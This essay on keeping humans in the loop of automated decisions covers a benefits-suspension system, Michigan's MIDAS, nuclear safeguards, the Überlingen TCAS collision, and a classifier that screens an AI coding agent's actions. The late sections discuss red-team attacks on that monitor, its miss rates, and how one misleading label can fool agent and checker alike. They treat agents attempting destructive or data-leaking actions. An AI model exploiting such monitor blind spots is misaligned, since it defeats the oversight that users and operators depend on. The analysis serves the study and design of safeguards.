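If the benefits office writes to each claimant and waits ten days before a suspension takes effect, claimants can provide evidence about their own income that no reviewer has.

If half of the 60 wrongly flagged claimants object in time, the delay protects 30 people a day. But the 1,140 correct suspensions also start ten days late, which costs 11,400 days of payments, or 380 for each person protected. The delay does more good than harm if:

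*rWhL* > *RD*

*W* is the number of wrong recommendations and *R* is the number of correct ones. *r* is the share of wrongly flagged claimants who object in time, *D* is the delay in days, and *L* is the number of days a wrongful suspension would otherwise last. Wrongly losing a day's payment is *h* times as bad as wrongly receiving one.

If *h* is ten, as in the earlier example, the delay is worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension would last more than 38 days. If reviewers already catch 40 of the 60 errors, the threshold rises to 114 days, because the delay then protects fewer people.

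The office could instead delay only the 400 suspensions a day that are based on an income record, including the 15 with outdated records. The break-even point would then be 51 days. If a tenth of the correctly flagged claimants also object, the office receives about 46 objections a day. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 23 hours a day and require about five extra reviewers. Phoning everyone would require 21 extra reviewers but could catch all 15 errors instead of seven or eight.

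Delaying each suspension doesn't solve a permanent shortage of reviewers, because the backlog keeps growing however long the delay is. The office could limit the system to the 677 recommendations a day that ten reviewers can check with the new screen, but about 500 payments a day that should stop would then continue.

The letter is also useless if the claimant never reads it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. The benefits office shouldn't treat silence as agreement, and should at least try a text message or a call before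 it stops a payment.

### Undoing mistakes and choosing the gravest cases

An agent's user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recall customer records that the agent has emailed to a stranger. A wrongful suspension is only partly reversible, because the office can pay the arrears the next day but can't undo an eviction. The office could make the suspension easier to reverse by offering a same-day emergency payment to anyone who objects.

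Somebody still has to notice a mistake before the office can reverse it. If one in 20 wrongly suspended claimants appeals, the office will reverse at most three of each day's 60 errors, however quickly it can restore a payment.

The office could also reserve its reviewers for people who would suffer most, such as families with no other income. An identity check and a phone call together take just over 19 minutes, so ten reviewers could do both for 140 files a day. At the usual error rate, seven of those files would be wrong, and the reviewers might catch nearly all of them. The other 1,060 suspensions would take effect without review and be subject to the legal restrictions on solely automated decisions. The selection would depend on the office's records, so it might miss a family whose new baby isn't on file.

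### Start a safeguard, but don't cancel it

When an automatic safeguard acts first, the designer has to decide who may overrule it. Under ONR's principles for nuclear plants, operators may start a protective action but may not cancel a correct one. For example, an operator who notices trouble before the automatic system detects it can start the cooling pumps early. Once the pumps are running, operators shouldn't be able to switch them off or turn them down during the first 30 minutes while a signal still indicates that cooling is needed. Operators at Three Mile Island did this to the emergency pumps.

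Operators may still step in if the safeguard fails, so they need a direct indication of whether plant conditions required the safeguard to act and whether it worked.

The rule favors starting the pumps over stopping them because stopping them wrongly may destroy the reactor core, while starting them needlessly may lose the company some production.

In the benefits office, the protective action is to hold a suspension, and any reviewer should be able to do that even if they only suspect an error. The software should also hold every suspension for which the two records show different dates of birth, and nobody should be able to release it until the dates match. A reviewer who thinks one date is a typing error would first have to correct it from an original document. The software could also stop all outgoing suspensions when the daily total is abnormally high, so that the office no longer depends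 on a supervisor noticing the surge.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working at two screens and guiding a third aircraft while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the crash. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger with two minutes left but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

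Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, although the copilot questioned this twice. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, and all 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigator.

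The controller had no display of the TCAS advisories to either crew. He thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the third aircraft. BFU was not certain that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left even if he had noticed that both aircraft were descending.

The rules contradicted each other. In 1997, the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, issued a training objective that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller, and ICAO (2002) reminded member states of it. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. FlightGlobal reported that each crew had followed its own country's procedures, and that neither had broken an ICAO standard that let pilots use their best judgement.

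Three months after the crash, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless complying is too dangerous. Law (2003), who managed the collision-avoidance programme at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reports that ICAO then strengthened its procedures to make this duty clear. Under the British version of the rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must obey the advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

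TCAS takes priority over the controller only when it tells the pilot how to avoid nearby traffic. It first warns of the traffic and gives this instruction later, if necessary. Until then, pilots must obey the controller. Drozdowski, in *ACAS Bulletin 22*, describes pilots who ignored controllers after only the first warning. The controller's duties also change when TCAS gives the instruction. EATMP's leaflet for pilots and controllers, *Interaction ATC and Pilots during an ACAS event* (2002), tells controllers not to try to change the path of an aircraft that is responding to TCAS.

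### How TCAS earned its priority

TCAS has one task, preventing collisions by changing how fast aircraft climb or descend. Aircraft move according to known physics, so engineers can simulate huge numbers of near misses. Kochenderfer (2009) explains that regulators require both simulations and flight tests before airlines can use such a system, because flight tests alone cover too few situations.

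The United States has required TCAS, a collision avoidance system, on larger airliners since the end of 1993, and by 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft carried it, according to the summary of *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). In the full article, Kuchar and Drumm put the rate of mid-air collisions between jet transports at about one in 100 million flight hours. That low rate is partly due to better air traffic surveillance.

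TCAS also depends on coordination, because it gives the two crews complementary instructions that work only if both obey. When the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, they made the Boeing pilot's correct response dangerous.

Even so, engineers had to keep correcting TCAS II. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes an update that addressed two potential safety problems, including one in how the system reverses an instruction to climb or descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) warned that planned changes to the airspace would require substantial modifications to the system. A safeguard can stop deserving priority when conditions change from those it was tested in.

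### When one AI checks another

Anthropic has replaced most human approvals in Claude Code with an automated check. A second AI program, called a classifier, examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, the agent tries a safer one or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

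Like TCAS, the classifier acts within the time available and doesn't get tired, but its task is far broader. Whether two aircraft will collide depends on a few measurable quantities. The same command, however, can be routine in a private software project but leak company secrets in a public one, so Anthropic had to give the classifier information about the destination.

The testing is also much newer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. An update can therefore open new gaps while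 it closes others, and Anthropic updates its classifier far more often than airlines replace TCAS.

The greatest worry is that the agent and its checker will make the same mistake. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in every 1,000 tasks and the checker misses 10% of these actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, one task in 10,000 ends in harm. Now suppose half of the harmful actions come from information that always misleads the checker too, such as a "temp" label on a folder of customer records. The checker then misses all of that half and 10% of the rest, or 55% in total, and one task in about 1,800 ends in harm.

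Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers used dangerous commands that researchers had planted, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would make the same errors as the agent. A checker from another company might help if the error comes from the agent's model, but not if both programs read the same wrong label. The checker needs evidence from another source, such as the contents of the folder.

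A second AI that reads the same employer record as the benefits system might also confuse the two people called Maria Silva, but a few lines of ordinary code that compare their dates of birth would not. That code also has a narrow task, and the office can test it on thousands of old cases, so there is more reason to give it TCAS's kind of priority than to give that priority to an AI reviewer.

### Using the system less, or not at all

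The office could let the system recommend a suspension only when the dates of birth match and the income record is less than a month old. Caseworkers would have to decide the excluded claims themselves, which would take 50 hours of work for every 100 claims. The office will be tempted to extend the limit from one month to three when money is short, so any change to the limit should require a new test.

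Michigan's experience is a reason to consider not deploying a system at all. Even when a person had reviewed the alleged fraud, 44% of the findings were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the automated ones, so the gap between this rate and the 93% for automated findings doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped. After people sued, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but that alone could still have left many innocent people accused.

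An organisation should compare the system with what would replace it. If caseworkers without the system also wrongly stop 5% of payments, abandoning it won't protect claimants. If they wrongly stop far fewer, the office needs a reason beyond speed to keep the system.

### Does removing the person make things worse?

One side of this disagreement shares Green's worry about a false sense of security. It holds that a reviewer who catches little only hides the risk and uses up money that could have gone to a better safeguard. Anthropic's experiment gives this view some support. Its classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Adding their vetoes would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

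The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the classifier missed, where human review was most needed. Perhaps some of the commands it missed also looked harmless to the testers.

However, the test included only six dangerous commands. The testers had also been clicking through routine requests, and a fresh reviewer who saw only a few serious ones might do better. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. At Überlingen, the Karlsruhe controller recognised the danger in time, and the only obstacle was a telephone that did not work.

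Crootof and colleagues object instead that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. They identify nine roles. A person may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, help the public use the system, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or serve only as proof that somebody has done something. They don't approve of all nine, and they want lawmakers to state which role the person is meant to fill, because each requires different powers. For example, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons only has to understand the decision.

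A person who catches few errors may still be useful if the legislature wants someone to answer for decisions or show respect. But a person's presence doesn't prove that they do either. A doctor who signs denials in batches, for example, doesn't hear anyone's objections.

### Could an appeal serve the same purposes?

An office can hear objections without having a person approve each decision first. A reviewer who compares two records never speaks to the claimant, so the claimant can't object until the office tells them what it plans to do. A hearing during the ten-day delay would give them a better chance to object than the review does. Whoever hears the objection must also have the power to decide it. Jotwell, an online law journal, cites *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that "the one who hears must be the one who decides".

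Responsibility doesn't depend on approving each case either. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who lacks these is only there to absorb the blame. The manager who chose the system, set its limits and can switch it off is a better person to hold responsible.

Someone can also give reasons afterwards, if the office recorded what the decision was actually based on. Without that record, the explanation may have been made up later. A timer can slow a process down as well as a person can.

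Respect is harder to replace. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong argument, that a human decision-maker is inherently more humane, from a weaker one, that people deserve someone who can consider their circumstances and hear their objections. They suggest the weaker argument may be more palatable, and a good appeal can satisfy it. Under the strong argument, an appeal comes too late because a machine has already judged the person. The strong argument may be a good reason to keep a human judge in criminal sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. It is less persuasive as a reason to keep a reviewer who spends four minutes comparing addresses.

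An appeal works only if people use it, and those in the worst trouble may be the least able to. The benefits office could therefore keep paying anyone who objects until a person decides their case, accept objections by phone, and have reviewers call the 140 households at greatest risk before their payments stop. It would still need its random checks to find people who should have objected but didn't.
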